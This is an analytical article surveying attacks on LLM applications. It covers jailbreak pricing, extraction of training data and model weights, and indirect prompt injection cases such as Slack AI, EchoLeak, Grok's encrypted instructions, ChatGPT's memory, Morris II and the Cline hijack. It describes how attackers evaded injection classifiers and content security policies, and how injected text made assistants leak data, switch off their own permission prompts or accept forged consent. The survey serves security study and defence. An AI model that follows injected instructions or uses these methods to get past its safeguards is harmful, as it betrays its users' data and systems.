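The price of finding a jailbreak may be a more useful measure than a count. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that reliably works across many requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found none below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Costs across the four models tested differed more than a hundredfold, and Grok 4.5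 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. A company that builds an application on either of those two gets little benefit from the progress of the others.

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend with human experts. One of its researchers reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though his team eventually broke every system it tried. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

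Jailbreaks have also become a political matter. In June 2026, soon after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken the model, SecurityWeek reported. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone to comply. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic has since restored access and drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A scale of this kind would be useful because getting past a model's refusal is much less serious than defeating the separate classifiers that block help with weapons.

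### What questions alone can take from a model

An application's answers can also reveal which model it uses. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services on six models. They extracted each service's prompt, ran it on all six models and picked the model whose answers were most similar to the service's. They identified the correct model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

Models also memorise some of their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. It eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it memorised, including real people's contact details. The researchers compared the output with a large collection of web pages and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct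 passages. ChatGPT had rarely leaked such text in ordinary conversation, so its chat training had hidden the memorised material without removing it. A model trained on customer records is likely to have the same problem, and an instruction in the system prompt would be a weak safeguard.

In 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues recovered some of a commercial model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Their attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, uses the structure of the model's last layer, which multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so however many prompts an attacker sends, the lists of scores all lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

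The attacker therefore collects more than h lists of scores and stacks them into a large matrix. The rank of that matrix, which is the number of independent directions in it, reveals h. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then gives W, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. The researchers reconstructed the full lists by raising the scores of different tokens in turn.

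For less than $20, they recovered this layer for two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Andriushchenko and colleagues confirm that raising a token's score on OpenAI's interface no longer affects the probabilities it reports. This change also disabled two published jailbreak methods.

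One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5. OWASP dropped model theft from the 2025 edition of its list, according to Real Python. Most companies that build on someone else's model have a more pressing concern in what their application can read and do.

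## Hidden instructions that steal data

Maria's assistant can read her email and her company's shared files. An outsider who wants those files cannot type into the assistant, but can send Maria an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of such attacks and named them indirect prompt injection.

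An attacker can plant hidden instructions in a web page and wait for a search to find it, or in an email that an assistant will process. Users can also introduce the instructions themselves by copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. A short instruction on a page can make the model fetch longer ones from elsewhere, so the page contains little that looks suspicious.

Greshake's team built test applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated search, email and address books. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They put their instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computers, so that nobody else would come across them. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text that came from a page. The instructions usually stayed in effect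 for the rest of the conversation.

These tests showed that the attacks were possible, but the researchers gave no success rates. They reported only that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents, but two years later another team used an indirect injection to extract data from it.

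### How the data leaves

An attacker who takes control of the model still needs a way to get the data out, because the model's answer goes to the victim. A web address can carry the data, since the part after the site's name can contain almost any text and the server that receives the request can record it. If the model writes a link to the attacker's server with a password at the end of the address, anyone who clicks the link sends the password to the attacker.

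The victim may not notice, because chat applications usually format answers with Markdown, which can display a phrase such as "more information" in place of a link's address. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, the hidden instructions gave Bing Chat only the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist. Bing Chat asked about the journalist's work and pen name, then recommended a website through a link that contained a scrambled version of the name.

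An image removes the need for a click. As soon as the answer appears, the browser requests the image from the server named in the image's address. If that address contains a password, the browser sends the password before the victim has read the answer. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when it works without the victim clicking anything.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that some chat services, including Slack and Discord, automatically fetch the page behind a posted link to show a preview. A chatbot that posts a link containing private data can therefore leak the data without anyone clicking, unless its developer has switched previews off.

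Agents give attackers more direct ways to steal data. For example, if an application can write to public code repositories, an injection could make it publish private data there (Microsoft, 2025). Even a tool that transmits no text can leak one bit of information if the attacker can observe whether the agent used it.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make these attacks possible: the system has access to private data, processes untrusted content, and can communicate externally. If one is missing, an injection may still distort an answer or delete a file, but it cannot send private data to the attacker.

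Willison listed 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which hidden instructions could steal data, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data could be sent out.

### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages in a company's Slack workspace. It searches the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user never joined. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the security company PromptArmor showed how one member of a workspace could exploit this search to steal an API key (a password for software) from another member's private channel.

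The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for how Slack AI should answer questions about the key. The victim, who had stored the key in a private channel, later asked Slack AI for it. Slack AI's search put both messages in the same context window. Slack AI then displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker, who had never had access to the private channel.

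The victim would have struggled to work out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only the victim's own message as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which used an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. Its citations were therefore an unreliable way to trace an attack.

SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* stresses that the attacker had to belong to the same workspace. That restricts the attack to insiders and anyone who has taken over an insider's account. PromptArmor feared this group would soon grow, because on 14 August Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers. An outsider could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor thought this would probably work, but had finished testing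 before the change.

Slack at first rejected the report, replying on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". The point about search was true but did not answer the complaint, which was that a public message could affect what Slack AI did with a private one. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day.

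Nobody has publicly identified a victim. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes a risk of data breaches and reports that Slack fixed the flaw.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and the company's internal websites. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that any outsider could extract this data by sending an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got past Microsoft's defences.

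Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question. Retrieval systems usually pick the passages that most resemble the question, so an email on one subject would come up for few questions. The researchers wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under headings on many office subjects, such as leave and staff induction. They did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

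The instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the most common Markdown notation for links and missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this stage, the attack worked only if the victim clicked the link.

The same variant worked for images, which the browser loads automatically. The researchers also had to get past a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images. The list had nearly 30 entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. Any of those services that would fetch whatever address it received could serve as a relay. The researchers found such a function in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one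 in Teams that required no action from the victim. The victim's browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Finally, the email contained an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

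Although the attack is called "zero-click", it still required somebody to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email. Employees with Copilot ask such questions as part of their work, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected them.

EchoLeak stole data only in the researchers' tests, and others had already demonstrated similar attacks on commercial products, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection causing actual data theft from a production system. Ravia claims more narrowly that it was the first zero-click attack on a major AI product that neither relied on specific user behaviour nor restricted what the attacker could take. Willison (2025), in a short post on Ravia's report, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

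Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. It was well placed to check, because any stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that assessments of the flaw's severity differed. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

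### Encrypted instructions and Grok, August 2026

EchoLeak used the victim's browser to send the data, but an agent that can browse the web can open the attacker's web address itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an earlier example, ShadowLeak, in which researchers hid instructions in an email to a user of ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent searched the user's Gmail account for private data and opened the attacker's address with the data included in it. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have no record of it. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

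Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar weakness. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how anyone with a website could attack users who asked Grok to summarise one of its pages. The page contained encrypted instructions, the key, and directions for decrypting them. A safety filter classifies text without running code, so it detects only meaningless characters. But Grok could run Python in a sandbox, where it decrypted the instructions and then followed them.

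Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, warning that a model able to run Python could receive encrypted instructions. In their test, Bing Chat decoded and followed text in Base64, an encoding that anyone who recognises it can decode. Many models can read Base64 without help, but they cannot decipher strong encryption from the characters alone, so the attack has to use the sandbox to decrypt the instructions.

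Adversa AI argues that this detour also makes the model more likely to follow the instructions. They reach the model as the output of a program it has just run, and the company believes that models give such output more weight than text from a web page. This would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's apparent source can influence a model more than the text's tags do. But Adversa AI does not report testing Grok with the same instructions unencrypted. It also says that it is an open question whether a weaker encoding would get past a particular product's filters.

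The decrypted text told Grok to construct another "decryption key". The "key" was a template that Grok filled with the user's name, approximate location, subscription plan and all the user's messages in the conversation. Grok then opened an address containing this "key", supposedly to fetch more material. It showed no warning and did not ask for confirmation. In the demonstration, the conversation included private health information.

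The attack put less data at risk than the one on Copilot, because it took the current conversation and some account details, whereas Copilot could search a company's files. A single conversation can still be very sensitive, because people tell chatbots things they would not put in a work email.

The same method did not steal data from Google's Gemini because Gemini could not connect to the attacker's server. Adversa AI's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register that Gemini's Python environment could not reach outside websites. Gemini's filters also missed the encrypted text, and encryption helped the researchers get answers that Gemini normally refuses to give, though their success rate had fallen sharply by August.

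Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa AI published it the next day, leaving out the attack text. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to The Register. No real victims are known.

xAI had dismissed similar reports before. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how instructions in an image could make Grok leak a user's chat messages and internet address. Three volunteers reproduced the leak at the first attempt. xAI said the flaw had no practical impact, and it closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational", as Willison noted at the time.

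### A bank transfer of two cents

The digital bank bunq offers its more than 20 million customers an assistant that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, attacked the assistant with a bank transfer. They sent €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the description field, which usually contains an invoice number or a greeting. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description along with the other records.

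The assistant then displayed a message that appeared to come from the bank and asked the customer to log in again. This was phishing, so the theft would have depended on the customer following the message. Many people might, since it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. Blue41 did not demonstrate that an attacker could extract data without the customer's help.

An attacker with the account numbers of 1,000 customers could send each of them two cents for a total of €20. But a bank transfer leaves a record of the sender's account, so the attacker would probably need a stolen account or one in a false name.

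bunq already had filters, which detected a crude injection with high confidence. They missed a version written to resemble ordinary transaction data. Blue41 discussed several repairs with the bank and confirmed that the ones it chose worked. This was a controlled test, and Blue41 mentions no customers who lost money. Blue41 sells software that monitors how AI agents behave, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that filters alone are not enough. The Copilot and Grok attacks support that conclusion, however, because both got past filters by other means.

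### What the fixes changed

Willison's three conditions show where the cases differ:

| Case | Untrusted content | Private data | External communication | Condition the fix removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Messages from any member of the workspace | The user's private channels | A link the user clicks | Unclear; Slack announced only a patch |
| EchoLeak | Email from anyone | Mail, files, chats and internal sites | An image the browser loads through Teams | Mainly external communication |
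| Grok | A web page the user asks about | Account details and the conversation | An address that Grok opens | None by 19 August 2026 |
| bunq | The description of a bank transfer | Account and transaction data | A phishing message the user has to act on | Unclear; the options covered untrusted content and links |

Slack's reply suggests that it did not want to stop Slack AI from reading public channels, so it may have restricted the links instead. For Copilot, Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip out the overlooked link notation and embedded images. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations, which would remove the untrusted content as well. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot might then ignore relevant information.

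The same trade-off explains why vendors usually start by restricting external communication. Maria needs her assistant to read mail from outsiders, but she would hardly notice if it stopped displaying images from unknown websites. Blue41 similarly recommends, in *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, a version of its case study that omits bunq's name, that banks withhold transaction descriptions from the model unless a question requires them and limit assistants' ability to generate links or ask for passwords.

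Rules about links and images are also easier to enforce. Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier that looks for injections is probabilistic, while a program that refuses to load images from unlisted domains is deterministic and works the same way however the attacker words the email. Microsoft therefore designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through, and tries to block the ways they could do harm.

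The guarantee covers only the routes the developers have thought of. Microsoft had blocked outside links and images before EchoLeak, but the researchers got around this with one overlooked notation and one permitted service that acted as a relay. In August 2026 other researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the Copilot attack as similar to the one on Grok. Anthropic designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages to prevent this kind of theft, and the design had impressed Willison, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

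Users can also create the three conditions themselves. If Maria connects her assistant to a mail tool from one company and a browsing tool from another, the mail tool gives it private data and outsiders' text, and the browsing tool gives it a way to send the data out. Each tool may be safe alone. Willison points out that the vendors cannot protect her from the combination, and advises users to avoid it altogether.

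## Hidden instructions that make agents act, persist and spread

EchoLeak and the attack on Slack AI exploited what an application could read. Many applications can also save notes about their users, send messages, edit files and run commands, so an injected instruction can continue to have effects after the answer it first influenced. If Maria's assistant keeps notes on her preferences, an instruction in the printing firm's email could become one of those notes and affect the answers she gets next month. If the assistant answers email by itself, it could pass the instruction to Tom in a message from Maria.

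Text can also gain authority when an application copies it, for example into a message or a settings file. People have more reason to trust a message from someone they know than one from a stranger, and a program that loads a settings file does not check who wrote each line.

### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves facts from one conversation and adds them to the context window of later ones, so users don't have to repeat themselves. The model saves a memory by calling a tool, so anyone whose text can influence the model may be able to write one.

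In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, who also reported flaws in Grok, told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in this way. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. Rehberger then combined the false memories with a known way of leaking data through image addresses, as he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. His attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac worked as follows:

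1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contains hidden instructions.
2. ChatGPT follows them and saves a memory, which contains further instructions for all future conversations.
3. The application loads this memory at the start of each new conversation.
4. ChatGPT adds an invisible image to its answers, and the image's address carries what the user and ChatGPT have just written to the attacker's server.

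The user has to open the malicious page only once. OpenAI had known about the image leak since April 2023, and in December 2023 it added a check that an address was safe to display. But the check ran on the user's side and only in the web version, so the gap remained in the iPhone app, and the Mac and Android apps shipped with it too.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 by blocking the images. The fix did not stop web pages from planting memories, and Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly. A false memory could still make ChatGPT give wrong or fraudulent answers, and could make it leak data again if someone found another way to send the data out.

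In October 2024 Rehberger went further and showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from GitHub pages he controlled. An attacker could therefore change what the hijacked ChatGPT did long after the victim had left the original page. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examines this demonstration in detail.

The security company Radware published a new way to extract data in January 2026, more than a year after OpenAI had repaired the Mac app. Its *ZombieAgent* describes a file that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory when a user shared it. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering any question. In Radware's demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data.

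### Morris II, an email worm in a laboratory

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, March 2024) presented a worm made of text, named Morris II after the worm that a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988.

They did not attack any existing product. To avoid releasing a real worm, they wrote their own email assistant and ran it on virtual machines on their laptops. The assistant stored all incoming and outgoing mail in a searchable database. When a new email arrived, it retrieved related messages, passed them to a model and sent the model's reply without asking anyone. If Maria and Tom both used this assistant, the worm would spread like this:

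1. The attacker sends Maria an email that contains the worm, and her assistant stores it.
2. Tom writes to Maria about something else. Her assistant searches its database for context and happens to retrieve the attacker's email.
3. The model obeys the instructions in that email. It copies them into its reply to Tom, along with email addresses and phone numbers from the other retrieved messages.
4. Tom's assistant stores the reply and may infect the next person who writes to him.

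Cohen and colleagues express the requirement as G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x. G is the model, x is the worm's text, w and y are the text before and after it in the context window, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The payload is the harmful part of the output, in this case the leaked contact details. Because the output repeats x, it can serve as the next assistant's input.

The researchers tested this on 50 real emails from one author's academic account, 25 received and 25 sent. They replayed each received email as if it had just arrived, with the other 49 and the worm in the database. They also varied how many messages the assistant retrieved, which made 250 queries in all. For Google's Gemini Pro, the results were:

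| Messages retrieved | Chance that the worm is among them | Chance that the model then copies it and leaks data | Emails received per infected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

The worm's rate of spread is the chance that it is retrieved multiplied by the chance that the model then copies it. Retrieving more messages makes it likelier that the worm is among them, but Gemini copied it less reliably from a long context. GPT-4 handled long contexts better, still copying the worm and leaking data in 30–50% of cases. A copy counted as a failure if a single character changed, while one leaked address or phone number was enough to count as a successful leak.

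They also built a version of the worm hidden in an image. Their application used the model's output to decide what to do with an email, and the image steered that decision towards forwarding the email. This version spread faster because it did not have to wait for another email to arrive.

A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

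Predicting an epidemic from these rates also requires knowing how many recipients the worm can infect. Suppose an infected assistant answers 100 emails a week and every tenth reply carries the worm. If one correspondent in 50 uses an assistant that automatically stores and answers email, the worm reaches a new victim about once every five weeks. A user who approved each reply would probably notice a block of strange instructions at the top.

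*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the study shows a worm is feasible but did not observe one on public email systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) has since examined worms that cross from one agent platform to another, but again in controlled environments.

### A Copilot setting that removed the safeguards

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has an agent mode that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asked for permission before running a command. But in the code editor VS Code, it could edit files in the current project without asking, including a file with a setting that turned off these permission requests.

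Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, also by Rehberger, describes how an attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in source code, a web page or a bug report. When the programmer asks Copilot to work with that material, Copilot changes the setting, which takes effect at once, and then runs the attacker's chosen command. Rehberger first made it open the calculator, and later made it download malware and connect the computer to a server from which he could control it. Instructions in invisible characters also worked, though less reliably.

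The confirmation step mattered because users could not rely on the models to refuse. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested several with Copilot in VS Code. The Stack reported that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users had to keep watching what the model did.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and a third researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found it independently. Rehberger pointed out other files that Copilot could edit to similar effect, including the settings of other agents in the same project. He would prefer a person to approve every edit before it reaches the disk.

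The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, or "High". insidejob's *GitHub Copilot prompt injection via PR descriptions enables RCE* rates it 9.6 and calls it critical. The higher score may come from a mix-up with CamoLeak, another Copilot flaw from 2025, which Brodt and colleagues rate 9.6.

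The score of 7.8 takes into account that the attack needs some action by the user. According to the record, an attacker could gain total control, but nobody was known to have exploited the flaw by 13 August 2025. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists Microsoft's estimate that exploitation was "less likely". The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program.

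### The hijacked release of Cline

In February 2026 an attacker hijacked a coding agent at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, and used the agent's access. Cline had set up the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to sort bug reports posted on its GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent started whenever anyone opened a report. The report's title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run shell commands. Any GitHub user could therefore try to run a command on the agent's machine through the title of a report.

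From there the attacker had to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The route was a cache where automated jobs on GitHub leave files for later jobs to reuse. Someone who can run code in an unimportant job may be able to alter these files, so that a job with access to credentials loads the altered versions. This is a known problem unrelated to language models.

The security researcher Adnan Khan published this chain of weaknesses on 9 February, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan stresses that he tested the injection on a copy of Cline's project. But the test was publicly visible, and the forensic investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concluded that the attacker found it before Khan announced anything, then used the injection to steal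 Cline's secrets.

On 17 February the attacker used a stolen access token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a service programmers use to install JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline replaced the release and revoked the token after about eight hours. The token still worked eight days after Khan's disclosure, so revoking it promptly could have prevented the release.

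Programmers who updated during those hours got an agent they had not asked for, but Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026). Luck or the attacker's restraint limited the harm, since the same script could have installed a program that steals passwords. The entry says that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection, which is reasonable caution because investigators cannot tell from a stolen token alone how the thief got it.

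Coding agents look for standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a planted file of this name in a customer's Downloads folder (Marc David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The file directed the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not establish how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

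### Seven stages of "promptware"

Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for attacks like these. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware and exploit an application's model to do harm. They divide such attacks into seven stages, following the "kill chain" that Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe network intrusions. Defenders use a kill chain to look for stages where they could interrupt an attack.

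The Cline attack came too late for their paper, but most of the stages can be applied to it:

| Stage | What happens | The Cline attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window | The title of a bug report |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its developer forbids | Possibly unnecessary, since Cline had allowed the agent to run commands |
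| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt explores what the application can reach | None reported |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Altered files in the cache, though these contain code and not prompts |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the hijacked application | None reported |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, users or machines | From the agent's job to the publishing credentials, then through npm to programmers' computers |
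| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | An unauthorised release that installed OpenClaw |

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to their abstract, at least 21 of these crossed four or more stages, but the introduction gives "at least fifteen", and both the breakdown by period and the case-by-case table add up to 22. They assign four stages to the ChatGPT memory attack and to the Copilot flaw, and five, the most for any case, to Morris II.

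None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

### How far the comparison with malware helps

The comparison helps in deciding what to repair. OpenAI blocked the data leak in the ChatGPT memory attack, but going through the stages shows that an attacker could still plant a false memory. Brodt and colleagues also found that researchers had concentrated on defences against the first two stages. They found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, one of which compares an application's output with its input to detect text that copies itself, and none against reconnaissance.

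The stage counts are weaker evidence that attacks have become more advanced, because they depend on broad definitions. Brodt and colleagues count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistence, since an assistant might retrieve it again. EchoLeak therefore has four stages, although the attacker only sent an email. If this kind of persistence did not count, five of the 22 cases would drop to three stages. The definition of privilege escalation is even broader and covers 33 of the 36 cases. Their table marks reconnaissance in only one case and command and control in two. Much of the seven-stage chain therefore comes from the older model of network intrusions, not from observed attacks on LLM applications.

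The rise since 2023 may also reflect what a few researchers chose to work on. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, and most are demonstrations by researchers. Twelve of the 36 are Rehberger's. Three of the nine cases with five stages, including Morris II, come from teams that included Nassi, one of the paper's four authors. The rise probably also reflects changes in the products, since nobody could plant a memory in ChatGPT before it had a memory feature.

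The damage an attacker could do depended mainly on the tools that developers had connected, rather than on the number of stages in the attack. Rehberger used three stages to make Anthropic's computer-use agent run malware from a web page, whereas Morris II used five to leak some contact details. Limits on the tools would have helped in both cases.

Promptware also behaves less predictably than most malware. A conventional program does much the same thing on every computer that can run it, while a prompt may fail when the provider updates the model or the context gets longer. Rehberger's instructions for ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find a new version. Once an injection leads to code execution, however, an attacker can switch to ordinary malware, which doesn't need the model. After the first command, the Cline attack relied mainly on the cache and the stolen token, and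 long-known security measures, such as keeping publishing credentials away from other jobs, might have stopped it.

Brodt and colleagues accept some of these limits. They write that attackers may skip or merge stages, and they offer the model as "a tool for structured thinking". Maria's employer could use it as a checklist to ask whether her assistant can save instructions, pass them on or run them. The employer could not judge from the number of boxes ticked how likely an attack is or how much it would cost.

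## What a platform adds to the risks of a model

Maria's employer chose the tools in her assistant and can remove any of them. People who use ChatGPT or a coding agent can add tools published by strangers, and they share the service with many other customers. Their security also depends on how the provider separates users and apps, and on who it allows to publish tools.

In February 2024 Wu and colleagues argued that an application built with a large language model can be unsafe even when the model behaves well. Text that is harmless by itself can do damage when another component acts on it, and sometimes the fault lies entirely in how two components are connected.

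### Actions, interactions and constraints

In Wu's framework, an action is what one object, such as the model or a plugin, does with its input on its own, as when the model turns a prompt into an answer. An interaction is a one-way transfer of information between two objects, as when the front end receives that answer. A constraint is a rule that restricts either of these. For example, a constraint on an action could forbid the model from writing links to outside images, and a constraint on an interaction could forbid the front end from loading an address that contains private data.

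Suppose the model produces data d under a constraint r₁, and a second constraint r₂ applies when the data pass to the next object. Wu and colleagues use d|r₁r₂ to denote the data that object receives. If nobody has built r₂, the object receives d|r₁, and anything that gets past r₁ reaches it without a further check.

Developers constrain a language model by writing a rule into the prompt or by training the model to follow it. Both methods only change the probabilities of outputs. Those probabilities also depend on everything else in the context window, so an attacker can look for wording that makes the forbidden output likely again. For example, ChatGPT refused a direct request to display an outside image, but complied when the image link was part of the solution to a puzzle and when the request came from a web page it read through a plugin.

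### Four weak points in GPT-4

The sandbox's failure to keep sessions apart is the clearest support for the argument. In the researchers' test, a user uploaded a file called secret.txt and deleted the session. When the user opened a new session on another device and asked for a list of files, the list still included secret.txt. The model had only stored a file and listed a folder as the user asked, so the failure was in the sandbox.

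A user who asks ChatGPT to merge all uploaded files into one document and then shares that document could accidentally leak a file from a session that no longer appears to exist. The test covered only one user's own sessions, so it does not show that strangers could read each other's files.

ChatGPT had a safeguard against instructions from web pages. When a page contained an instruction to save the chat history in a document, ChatGPT asked the user whether to go ahead. The researchers then added sentences to the page that gave consent and said there was no need to ask, and ChatGPT saved the document without asking. Consent from the user and consent written on the page both reach the model as text in the context window, and the model accepted the page's text in place of the user's consent. A confirmation button outside the model would avoid this problem, because text on a web page cannot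 trigger it.

The front end had two weaknesses of its own. It displayed all 50 of the pornographic or violent images that the researchers tried, because nothing checked what an image showed. An attacker could also get around OpenAI's check on image addresses, which was meant to prevent them from carrying private data to an attacker. Before loading an image, the front end sent the address to OpenAI's server for approval. Wu's team could not see the server's code, but their tests suggested that it approved any address that had already appeared in the conversation. When they had a plugin return a document containing the complete address, the check let the address through.

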